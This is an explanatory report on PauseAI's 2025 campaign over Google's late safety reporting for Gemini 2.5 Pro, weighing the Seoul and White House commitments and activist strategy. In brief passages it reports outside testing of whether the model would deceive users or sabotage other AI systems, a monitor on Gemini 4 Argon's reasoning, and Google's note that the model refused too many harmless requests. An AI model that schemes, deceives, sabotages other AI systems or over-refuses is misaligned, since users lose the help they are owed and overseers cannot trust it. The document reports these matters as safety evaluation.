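Google published the first card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, alongside a version called "Preview", which was the same model under a new name. Google had run the card's benchmark tests on the 25 March version, and later relabelled the results "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". It had therefore not spent those three weeks improving the model described in the card. If Google had finished its safety tests before the release, as both Doshi and the spokesperson said, the delay was only in writing up the results.

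The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) contains little text. A table comparing the model with its competitors fills most of a page, while the safety results consist mainly of five automated scores. According to one score, the rate at which the model broke Google's content rules in text was 3.6 percentage points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Google said the model's main safety limitations were that it refused too many harmless requests and sounded "preachy". Google also said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it left out the results and promised a report on them soon. It did not mention outside testers. An expert on AI governance told Kahn and Nolan (2025) that the card was "meager" and "worrisome".

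On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included the missing results on help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, the automation of AI research, and deception by the model. Google concluded that the model had not reached a dangerous level in any of these areas, though its hacking skills had improved significantly. In another update on 9 May, Google explained that the March model had crossed an internal alert threshold for assisting cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous so that it has time to prepare. It said it would test models more often and speed up its protective measures.

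The public had good reason to want this finding before hundreds of millions of people could use the model. Google judged that the model was not yet dangerous, but outsiders could not examine that judgement until a month after Google had acted on it. The judgement may well have been right, and nothing suggests that the delay caused any harm.

The fuller card also mentioned "third party external testers" but did not name them or give their results. The omission mattered most for chemical weapons. Google wrote that its own staff asked the model open-ended questions about biology but not about chemistry, which the outside testers covered.

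*Gemini 2.5*, Google's June technical report on the whole model family, gives more detail about these testers. Google says it paid a small set of independent groups, some commercial and some from civil society, to look for risks with their own methods. One group tested whether the model would deceive its users or sabotage other AI systems, and found it about as capable of scheming as other models. Google still did not name the groups. It gave them a version from early May, so the testing described in the report came after the March release and did not cover the final version.

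### The protest on 30 June

PauseAI UK held the protest on a Monday, the day after a weekend conference for its supporters. The organisers said in *PauseCon London 2025* that they would use "having so many of us together in one place" to hold their biggest protest so far, and offered accommodation for up to 50 people. The conference is why the protest came more than three months after the release. It also brought in people from abroad, including Louis Bergman, who lobbies the American Congress about AI and flew in from Philadelphia.

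The protesters met in Granary Square, by the canal at King's Cross, and staged a mock trial of Google outside its offices in Handyside Street. Their slogan was "Stick to your commitments." Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, hosted the event. Loubser recalled in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* that two years earlier Miller and Alistair Stewart had held a protest in the same part of London that nobody else attended.

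It is unclear how many people came. The PauseAI event page lists 129 attendees, but that number probably comes from online registrations, and some people who register for a free event do not turn up. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, a roundup on the effective altruism forum, put attendance at about 60. In the local newspaper, Foot's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* reported before the protest that PauseAI expected more than 100 people, and Loubser's report afterwards gave no figure. Around a hundred is a reasonable guess, which would be a large turnout for PauseAI at the time, though small for a protest in central London.

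PauseAI made three demands, which it later repeated in its open letter. It wanted Google to define deployment, set a timeline for safety reports and name its outside testers. The first demand answered Doshi, because if a model that anyone can use counts as deployed, calling it experimental does not postpone the safety report. The third would have made Google answer a question it had already avoided. Nolan and Kahn reported in April that Google had not told them whether it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI, or to its American counterpart. Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini.

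PauseAI was mostly careful with the facts in this campaign, but it had to correct one claim on its event page. It first wrote that Google had pledged to test its models "with independent third-party evaluators before release". It later changed this to say that Google had agreed only to consider such evaluators' results "as appropriate", which is much closer to what Google signed. The page still gives the wrong date, 2025, for another of Google's promises, an international code of conduct from October 2023.

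### A narrow demand and a moratorium

On the protest page, PauseAI called its request "simple" and asked only that Google honour promises it had already made. It wrote that it needed basic accountability "right now", though it did not hide that it ultimately wanted a moratorium.

PauseAI connected the two by arguing from precedent. It accepted that current models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. But it expected capabilities to jump unpredictably, making thorough testing of each generation necessary, and competition to make companies more tempted to cut corners. It asked how anyone could hold companies to account once the risks were existential if the public let Google ignore its commitments while the risks were low. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* added that holding Google responsible would help governments pass AI regulation later.

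This argument is reasonable, and it is much easier to accept than the case for a pause. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction can still want companies to report their tests on time. The argument also explains why PauseAI made a demand that would barely have slowed Google down. Google said it had done its tests before the release, so publishing the results on the same day would have delayed the model by a few weeks at most.

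In person, the protesters talked much more about the moratorium and the reasons for it than about the Seoul promises. Loubser's article in the Islington Tribune has two sentences on the promises, and most of the rest is about extinction and jobs. Bergman told her that AI would kill "you and your kids" unless people quickly secured the sort of regulation that already applies to meat packers and hairdressers. Tom Bibby, who handled PauseAI's communications, told her that everyone was very likely to die if anyone built an AI that nobody could control. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, talked about law graduates in Germany struggling to find work.

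The headline drew on the quotations, using "It's going to turn out bad" and not mentioning safety reports. By contrast, headlines about the February 2024 protest at OpenAI were at least as much about the Pentagon as about a pause. It is harder to interest a newspaper in a late document than in a military contract, and protesters who fear for their lives will naturally want to talk about that instead. The choice of topic also made things easier for Google. Its spokesperson told Loubser that the company would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting", which answered none of the three demands.

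### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI UK then took the same demands to politicians. Its volunteers emailed their MPs and asked them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The group published the letter on 29 August, after sharing it exclusively with TIME.

TIME reported 60 signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. Only 14 are MPs, out of 650 in the House of Commons. Another 22 sit in the House of Lords, including the bishops of Oxford and Leeds. The other 27 are members of the devolved legislatures, ten each in Scotland and Northern Ireland and seven in Wales. Headlines about "British lawmakers" were accurate, but most readers probably pictured the House of Commons, which would have the most power over any law on testing AI.

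The signatories' political range was more impressive than their number. PauseAI UK counts more than ten parties among them, and they include former defence secretary Des Browne, digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne and Green MP Carla Denyer. Politicians who agree on little else could all sign because the letter asked so little of them. It warned that advanced AI might cause human extinction but did not call for a pause, so PauseAI can't count its signatories as supporters of one.

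The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They rejected Doshi's explanation, writing that a label such as "experimental" does not free Google of its obligations when anyone on the internet can use the model. Steven Croft, the bishop of Oxford, told TIME to imagine a carmaker that asked the public for feedback "when the brakes don't work". The comparison is unfair to Google in one respect, since the company said it had tested Gemini but had not published the results.

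The letter also left out some of what Google had done. It told Hassabis that a month after the release "only a minimal 'model card' appeared", without any substantive detail about outside evaluations. By August, Google had published the 17-page card and the June technical report, which summarises the outside testers' findings. PauseAI's background paper for the letter, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, does mention "further technical reports" and correctly points out that none of them names the testers. The letter would have been fairer to Google, and just as damaging, if it had said the same.

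### What Google told TIME

In response, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson added that UK AISI and other outside testers rigorously checked its models "as part of our development process", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March, although the statement above suggests that the institute tested the model before then. TIME also learned the names of three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Apollo specialises in testing whether AI models scheme against their users, so it may well be the unnamed group in Google's technical report that ran such tests.

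The wording of the statement shows why PauseAI had asked for dates as well as names. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quoted the same statement in Fortune that day but omitted the detail about timing, so readers could not tell from it that the British government's testers had received the model late. An evaluation after release can still help a company improve the next version or withdraw a dangerous model, but it cannot influence the decision to release.

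These disclosures are the campaign's clearest result. Google did not answer the question about UK AISI in April but did in August, when a journalist asked about a letter from dozens of politicians. It did not say when the three companies had tested the model. In the statements that TIME and Fortune published, it did not agree to any of the three demands.

### Why PauseAI chose Google

Other companies had done as badly or worse. TIME noted that Elon Musk's xAI had released Grok 4 in July and had not published a safety report by the end of August. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card. OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Nolan compared Google's card with Meta's for Llama 4, which was about as short and drew similar criticism.

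Miller told TIME that PauseAI was concerned about these cases too and had focused on Google because it was nearby. This is a fairly good practical reason, since a small British group can stand outside Google DeepMind's office, and British politicians have more influence over a company that employs thousands of people in Britain than over xAI. Google may also have had more to lose, because DeepMind's leaders had spent years warning of the dangers of AI and had a better reputation for caution than Musk or Meta.

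The letter mentioned no company other than Google, though, so readers could easily have concluded that Google was unusually secretive, when it published more than some of its competitors. The signatories wrote that they were troubled to see Google "among the first to abandon" standards it had helped to set. The word "among" makes this defensible, but it was still strange to single out one of several companies with the same failing. If a company is criticized more for publishing a report late than a competitor is for publishing none, it may decide that reporting is not worth the trouble.

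Miller told TIME that voluntary commitments "are just not working" and called for "real regulation", which would have covered all of the companies. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, however, the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration. PauseAI UK's London march in February 2026 was also aimed at several companies. According to PauseAI (2026), the marchers asked the chief executives of leading AI companies to support a pause publicly. This was a larger demand than the 2025 campaign's request about safety reports.

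### How Google has reported since

Google has published documentation faster for its later models. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August 2025, the day the company opened that model to subscribers. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers the model's dangerous capabilities, came out in November, the same month as the model. The equivalent results for Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken 34 days to appear.

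PauseAI may have contributed to this, but it deserves little of the credit. The Deep Think model card came out four weeks before the parliamentarians' letter, so it was not a response to the letter. Google had also faced criticism from the press and independent experts since April, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025.

PauseAI also wanted Google to commit to a timeline for publishing its reports. In its April 2025 model card, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once for each family of models, after making the family generally available. This set no limit on how long people might use a model before the report came out. Even if Google now published every report on the day of release, it would not be committed to doing so next time.

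Google does not appear to have adopted PauseAI's definition of deployment either. It announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, restricted access at first, and later opened the model to paying subscribers. Google DeepMind describes this as strengthening its safeguards "before broad availability". The staged release was more cautious than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google gave to all its users within days, but it also makes PauseAI's definition harder to apply. Argon was surely deployed under that definition once subscribers had it, since anyone can buy a subscription, but the wording does not clearly cover an earlier stage when only selected customers had access.

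The demand that Google name its outside testers has fared worst. After Gemini 3 came out, Zvi complained about how little the public knew of the outside testing and wrote that he did not understand why Google would not name the institutions involved. He argued that named testers could at least confirm Google's basic account on the day of release, even if their full reports took longer. The AI Agent Index, a survey of AI agents hosted by MIT, also records that Google mentions third parties in its testing of the Gemini app without naming them. These complaints concern particular documents, and Google sometimes names testers elsewhere, as it did to TIME. But PauseAI asked for a clear account of every release, with dates, and readers instead have to piece the list of testers together from statements to the press.

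Google also still decides for itself whether to involve outsiders. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, provides for outside parties "where required or appropriate". Google's product page for Gemini 4 describes several protective measures for Argon, including software that monitors the model's reasoning and stops it when necessary, but names no outside safety testers. A product page is not the obvious place to name them, so the omission is weak evidence that Argon had none.

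In October 2026 a House of Commons committee questioned Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic about safety testing. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's representatives supported some mandatory rules. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind would not back them and said his company's priority was to work on standards. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, had not signed PauseAI's letter, but he told Wired he wanted the hearing to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. Officials confirmed that UK AISI still sees a model before its release only if the company chooses to share it. Its director, Henry de Zoete, added that the institute could not block a release even if it considered the model dangerous.

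## Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

Google says it kept the Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and PauseAI says it violated them. PauseAI is right on at least one point: Google took months to tell the public whether any government had tested the model. Its complaint about the late safety report is weaker, because the commitments set no deadline for such reports. Google also promised to assess the model's risks before deploying it. It says it did, but it has not published enough detail for anyone else to be sure.

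### What Google signed

Google and 15 other companies agreed to the commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). TIME and Nolan both misdated the summit to February in their articles on the parliamentarians' letter. The commitments document has an introduction and eight numbered commitments, and four passages are relevant to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The wording below comes from *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

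| Passage | What the companies promised | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | To "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | No date |
| I | To assess a model's risks, and to consider internal and external evaluations "as appropriate" | Before deployment, among other times |
| VII | To "provide public transparency" on how they carry out I to VI, unless the risk or the loss of commercial secrets would outweigh the benefit to society | No date |
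| VIII | To explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and the public help to assess risks | No date |

TIME and Nolan both merged two of these passages, writing that the companies had promised to "publicly report" their risk assessments as well as their models' capabilities. In the document, those words apply only to capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. The companies promised openness about risk assessment in commitment VII, which has exceptions.

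The companies did set themselves one deadline. Each was to publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks, before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Google had published its framework in May 2024. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The drafters set a date for frameworks, so Google can also argue that they deliberately left model reports without one.

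### Is an "experimental" model deployed?

The signatories defined "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deployment". Google called the March release experimental and promised a model card once the model went into production, as if only a production release counted as deployment.

This is hard to accept. In ordinary usage, a company has deployed software once its intended users can use it, and by the end of March anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free. Under Commitment I, companies should also consider a model's "foreseeable use and misuse", and a criminal can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Google's argument would be stronger if it had given the model only to a few hundred selected testers.

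But the dispute over the word matters less than PauseAI and Google both implied. Of the four passages, only commitment I mentions deployment as a deadline, and it requires an assessment by then. If Google tested the model before 25 March, as it says, it met that deadline under either definition. Neither VII nor VIII ties the publication of a report to the day of deployment, so Google could have accepted PauseAI's definition and still published its safety report weeks after deployment. To prevent that, PauseAI also needed its second demand, a timetable for reports.

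### Did Google assess the risks first?

Under commitment I, companies "will" assess a model's risks before deploying it, and they "should" consider the results of evaluations "as appropriate". This wording makes the assessment a firm promise but largely leaves the use of outside testers to the company's judgement.

The evidence that Google kept the firm promise comes from Google. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that it had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. In the June technical report, Google says it keeps assurance evaluations separate from the team that develops the model, and that an internal safety council sees the results when it reviews a release.

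Google therefore probably assessed some of the risks in time, but it is less certain that these included the worst ones. According to the report, Google tested for banned content, bias and child safety to decide on releases, but it tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or help with weapons, at regular intervals and when it expects or sees exceptional progress. The report gives no date for the dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google ran its deception tests on the March version, but it could have done so before or after the public got access. The spokesperson's statement would be true even if Google had finished only the content tests by 25 March.

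When the first model card came out without dangerous-capability results, Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, wrote that the omission suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, also report his other explanation, that Google had finished the tests but was holding back the results until a fuller launch. That would fit what Google's head of product for Gemini had said two weeks earlier. Nothing published since then rules out either explanation.

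If the dangerous-capability tests did come late, Google could cite its safety framework in its defence. The framework sets alert thresholds low enough that if one model stays below them, models developed before the next round of tests are unlikely to be dangerous. That is a sensible way to schedule tests, but it would be a poor defence here, because in commitment I companies promise to assess the risks before deploying "that model or system", not an earlier one. Google also wrote that it ran the full set of tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model had improved so much over its predecessor.

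Critics also objected that UK AISI received the model only after its release. This did not breach commitment I, because the companies agreed only to consider outside results as appropriate. The British government is also not Google's "home government", which the signatories defined as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, in Google's case the United States. UK AISI could still count as an independent evaluator, but Google did not promise at Seoul to give any particular evaluator a model before release.

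Some companies had made a promise like that six months earlier, at the Bletchley summit in Britain. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) says four leading developers agreed there to open their systems to testing before deployment, and cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British institute the agreed access by late April 2024. The Seoul signatories settled for the softer wording a month later, when that problem was already public.

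Google still took a step backwards when it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro late, because it had given UK AISI an earlier Gemini model before deployment. The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* called that earlier access minimal, because the model came with its safety training and filters in place. Testers who can't switch off the filters learn less about what a model could do for someone who bypasses them.

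There is no proof that Google broke commitment I. Google broke the commitment if it ran its dangerous-capability tests after 25 March, and it could largely settle the question by publishing the test dates.

### Was the safety report too late?

Google reported some of the model's capabilities at release by announcing its benchmark scores. It did not describe the model's safety limitations until it published the first model card 22 days later, and it did not publish the dangerous-capability results until 34 days after release. If the introduction's promise to report limitations and commitment VII's promise of transparency applied from the day of release, Google did not meet either during those weeks.

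Google's best defence is that neither passage sets a deadline and that it did eventually publish most of what its critics wanted. A spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". Google does not seem to have relied on the exceptions in VII, and it would have struggled to do so, because if the test results were safe to publish on 28 April, they were probably safe to publish on 25 March.

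The opposing argument is that a promise to inform people usually means informing them while the information is still useful. The British government's announcement of the commitments quoted Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who expected them to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". People deciding whether to trust a new model need the test results when they start using it. On the discussion site LessWrong, one defender of the letter argued that most people would take a promise to report as a promise to report by deployment. Another commenter agreed, and wrote that if Google had meant something else, it should have specified a period such as two months.

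The introduction partly supports this reading, because the promise to report capabilities is part of a wider commitment to follow "current best practices". Publishing a safety report on the day of release was common in 2025. OpenAI did so for o3 and o4-mini on the same day that Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the practice was far from universal, as OpenAI's delay over Deep Research shows, so same-day reporting is difficult to treat as an agreed standard.

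Another comment in the LessWrong discussion made a reasonable case for a deadline of one month after release, arguing that a same-day deadline would lead companies to rush their tests and make safety staff prioritise badly. Google's first card would have met the one-month deadline, but the dangerous-capability results would have missed it by three days.

Google may have broken a smaller commitment. The signatories accepted that their approaches might change, but promised to explain any changes and the reasons for them "through public updates". If Google's policy of one full report per model family was new, the company had to explain publicly why it made the change, and its statement to Kahn and Nolan, as they reported it, gave no reasons.

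Google did not violate the wording of commitment VII, but it defeated much of the commitment's purpose for about a month. The lack of a deadline is a weak excuse for a company that says the tests were already complete.

### Did Google explain who was involved?

Commitment VIII requires companies to explain whether outsiders test their models, but it does not require them to use outside testers. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* pointed out this distinction within days of the summit. A company could comply by announcing that no outsiders had tested its model. Google's silence is harder to excuse because the promise is easy to keep.

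Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked in April 2025 about testing by the British and American government institutes, and neither of that month's model cards identified any outside testers. Google's June technical report gave a much better account. Outside groups used the model for several weeks, could turn off the safety filters available to them, and wrote their own reports. They covered hacking, weapons, deception, radicalisation and harm to democracy. Google's experts then judged how serious the findings were.

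This account satisfies much of Commitment VIII. The companies promised to explain "how" outsiders take part, which arguably doesn't require naming them, so PauseAI's demand for names and exact dates went further than the text. But governments are the first example of outsiders in VIII, and the June report does not mention whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google could reply that VIII has no deadline either, and that it told TIME about UK AISI in August. This defence is weaker than it is for VII, because the June document was the detailed report that Google had been promising since April, so readers had no reason to expect a fuller explanation later. It also doesn't take weeks to write up whether a government body has a copy of a model.

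Google could also argue that VIII commits companies only to "explain", whereas VII commits them to "public transparency". It might have explained everything privately to the British and American governments. But under the heading above VII and VIII, the signatories promised to be transparent to "external actors", and their list of these includes civil society, academics and the public. An explanation given only to governments would leave most of them out.

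The August disclosure to TIME partly remedied the problem. Commitment VIII does not prescribe a format, so a statement to a journalist can count as an explanation. But this one was incomplete because Google did not describe what access the institute had or what part its findings played in the assessment. Google also did not mention the American institute, which belongs to its home government, although Nolan and Kahn had asked about it in April.

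Google therefore broke commitment VIII, at least from the June report until the end of August, and only partly made up for it later. The breach was small in practical terms, since one sentence in the model card would have prevented it.

### What PauseAI alleged

PauseAI's formal accusation was more careful than its slogans. In both *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* and the background paper for the parliamentarians' letter, PauseAI claimed that Google had violated the "spirit" of commitment I and "explicitly violated" commitment VIII.

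The claim about commitment VIII holds up well, but the claim about I is muddled. PauseAI based it on the first report being published late and not mentioning outside testing, but I is about assessing risks and VII is about publishing. PauseAI did not quote VII in the background paper, though it was the natural basis for the complaint about lateness. The sentence on evaluations in I refers to "internal and external evaluations", but PauseAI replaced the first two words with an ellipsis, so the sentence appears to cover only external evaluations. The omission is not very serious, because PauseAI kept the words "as appropriate", but it makes the promise look more specific than it was.

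The early publicity for the June protest contained a larger error, which the organisers corrected. The two versions of the event page differ in several places.

| | Early page | Corrected page |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul promise on outside testers | To test with them "before release" | To consider their results "as appropriate" |
| Request to Google | "Conduct proper external testing" before release and publish the results | Publish "timely and transparent reports" on its own pre-deployment tests |
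| White House and G7 promises | Google appears to have violated these too | Google appears to have violated these "at least in spirit" |
| First model card | No mention of external evaluations | The same, but "some internal evaluations" |

The most important change was to the request. PauseAI first asked Google to honour a promise that Google had not made in Seoul. On the corrected page, it asked for something much closer to commitment VII and added the three specific demands. Both versions misleadingly said that experts looking for the testing report in March had found "No external evaluation". This could mean either that nobody outside Google had tested the model or that Google had published nothing about such testing. Only the second was known at the time.

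### The stricter promise to the White House

PauseAI could have made a stronger case from an older document. In July 2023 Google and other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which the White House published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The commitments apply only to models more powerful than anything already released. Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over competitors, so it could hardly deny that the model qualified, and Nolan and Kahn thought it was "almost certainly" in scope. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, so they did not lapse when President Biden left office.

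The wording on reports is much more specific than in the Seoul text. The companies promised to publish a report for "all new significant model public releases". Each report should include the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies may leave out details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

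This promise covers "public releases," so it applied even though the model was experimental, because Google had released it to the public. The first model card also lacked the required dangerous-capability results. A company that publishes a full report once per model family will break this promise if it later adds a significantly more powerful model without a new report.

The White House commitments also go further on outside testing. The companies promised internal and external "red-teaming", which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and said they would draw on independent experts for all major public releases. In the introduction, the White House described a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and listed external testing as part of it. PauseAI's early event page wrongly attributed a similar duty to the Seoul commitments. The outside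 tests that Google described in June were of a later version, and the company has not shown that any outsider tested the model before the March release.

Even so, the White House text sets no deadline for the reports, so Google could make the same defence as it does under VII. The accusation that Google broke the 2023 promise is stronger than the one under VII, because the promise covers each release and lists what the report must contain. But the accusation still depends on reading "publish" to mean "publish promptly".

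### A critic's concession

Some people who care about AI safety thought the dispute was misplaced. After the parliamentarians' letter came out, a critic on LessWrong argued that Google had not necessarily broken any promise, because neither the Seoul text nor the White House text requires a report at the time of release. The critic also thought public release was a bad time to share information, because most of the danger comes from models that companies use internally, and that Meta and xAI were doing far worse.

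A defender of the letter replied with PauseAI's analysis and added that the letter understated the problem. TIME had since reported that UK AISI did not get the model before release, although pre-release testing is much of the institute's purpose. The critic apologised for not having read everything and agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but doubted whether these particular commitments were worth caring about. The concession carries some weight because it came from an opponent of the letter, but it does not settle the disagreement about commitment I because the critic did not specify which commitment Google had broken.

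There are good reasons to share the critic's doubt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks that 12 developers had published since the Seoul summit, and found their promises so vague that it was hard to tell whether the companies had kept them. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored only 54 per cent, three times the median. The Seoul text also has no separate rules for models that a company uses only internally, which the critic expected to pose most of the risk.

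One of the defenders said the month's delay mattered mainly because it suggested that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release and had involved no outsiders at all. That would be a far more serious failing than a late report, but the delay is weak evidence for it, since a company can finish its tests and be slow to write them up. The dates of Google's internal tests would be much better evidence, but PauseAI demanded exact timelines only for tests by governments and other outsiders.

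## Holding companies to their own promises as a strategy

Many of the protests at OpenAI and Google, including PauseAI's campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro, use some form of the same method. Protesters find a public promise a company has made, show that the company has broken it, and ask only that the company keep its word. If it refuses, they argue that its promises need to be legally binding. The method suits groups with few members and little money, but it depends on companies continuing to make promises that protesters can use.

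### The method, step by step

Protesters need a promise with a date and a fixed wording. A policy document or a signed declaration is best, because a company can easily explain away a remark in an interview. Protesters should also save a copy, since companies edit their websites.

Protesters then have to show that the company has not kept its promise, which is usually the hardest part. If the promise has no deadline, as with the Seoul commitment to be open about risk assessment, the company can easily defend itself. It can also do so if protesters exaggerate, as the 2024 dispute over PauseAI's publicity showed.

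Protesters who use this strategy ask only that a company keep its promise, which makes it harder for the company to dismiss the demand as unrealistic, as companies often do. Google can say that about a moratorium, but it can hardly say it about a safety report it has agreed to publish.

If the company refuses or only partly complies, the protesters cite this as evidence that regulation is needed. But demanding compliance can also weaken the case for a law, because a company that gives in can then claim that voluntary promises work.

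### Alinsky, Keck and Sikkink

Saul Alinsky, a community organiser from Chicago, gave the best-known version of the idea in *Rules for Radicals* (1971). His fourth rule is to make opponents live up to their own rule book. He thought no organisation could follow its own rules completely, so an organiser would always find a gap to exploit.

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described a longer-term version of this strategy, which they called "accountability politics", in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), their study of international campaigns. Once a government has publicly committed itself to a principle, campaigners can expose the gap between what it says and what it does. A standard example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet Union and 34 other states promised, among other things, to respect human rights. The Act was not a binding treaty, but dissidents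 in Moscow formed a group to record breaches, and Western governments raised these breaches at later meetings.

The Seoul commitments, like the Helsinki Act, have many signatories and no court to enforce them. But the dissidents could appeal to foreign governments that had signed the Act and were keen to use it against Moscow. People protesting at AI companies have no such ally in Washington, where the Trump administration has mostly opposed new restrictions on AI. They have to rely more on a company's staff and customers, and on politicians elsewhere.

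### Why a group that wants a pause asks for less

A newly broken promise gives reporters a story, whereas PauseAI's demand for a pause is the same every month. Asking a company to keep its promises also attracts people who would not sign a call for a pause, and there may be many of them even among those who worry about AI. In June 2025, a commenter on a forum thread by Elmore guessed that most effective altruists, and most members of the related rationalist community, would oppose a pause, at least for now. He thought they would also disapprove of the companies for racing each other and fighting regulation. People with those views could still support a demand for prompt safety reports, like the one 60 British parliamentarians backed that summer.

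Outsiders can also check whether a company has met a small demand. Anyone can see, for example, whether Google has published the timetable that PauseAI asked for. It would be much harder to confirm that Google had paused, because companies train their models in private data centres.

### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

Protesters usually examine one promise by one company. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined all eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations, and answered each one for every company using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on about 76 per cent of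 them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results, and the individual scores fit the lower figure. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 per cent, but those without models that generate sound or images passed automatically.

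A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero, even though only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed how the companies behaved.

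The results on public reporting are easier to interpret, because the companies had promised the disclosure itself. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. OpenAI, the top scorer, failed on reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

OpenAI and Google, the companies that protesters have most often accused of abandoning their promises, ranked first and third. They also build some of the most capable models, so protesters have other reasons to target them. But the ranking suggests a bias in the method, since a company that promises and publishes a lot gives its critics more to quote than a company like Apple does.

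Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also suggest that companies report on their progress, for example six months after signing. Either change would have helped PauseAI, which had to argue about what Google's promises meant before it could argue that Google had broken them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause development and deployment if it could not get the necessary safeguards ready in time, a much more demanding commitment than publishing a report. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes that it introduced in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,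 an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The pledge always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic promised to make a serious effort to persuade the American government to regulate.

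On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy, without the pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of their helping to make a weapon was low. But it also had no strong evidence that the risk was high, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required at higher levels. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

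Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that they saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

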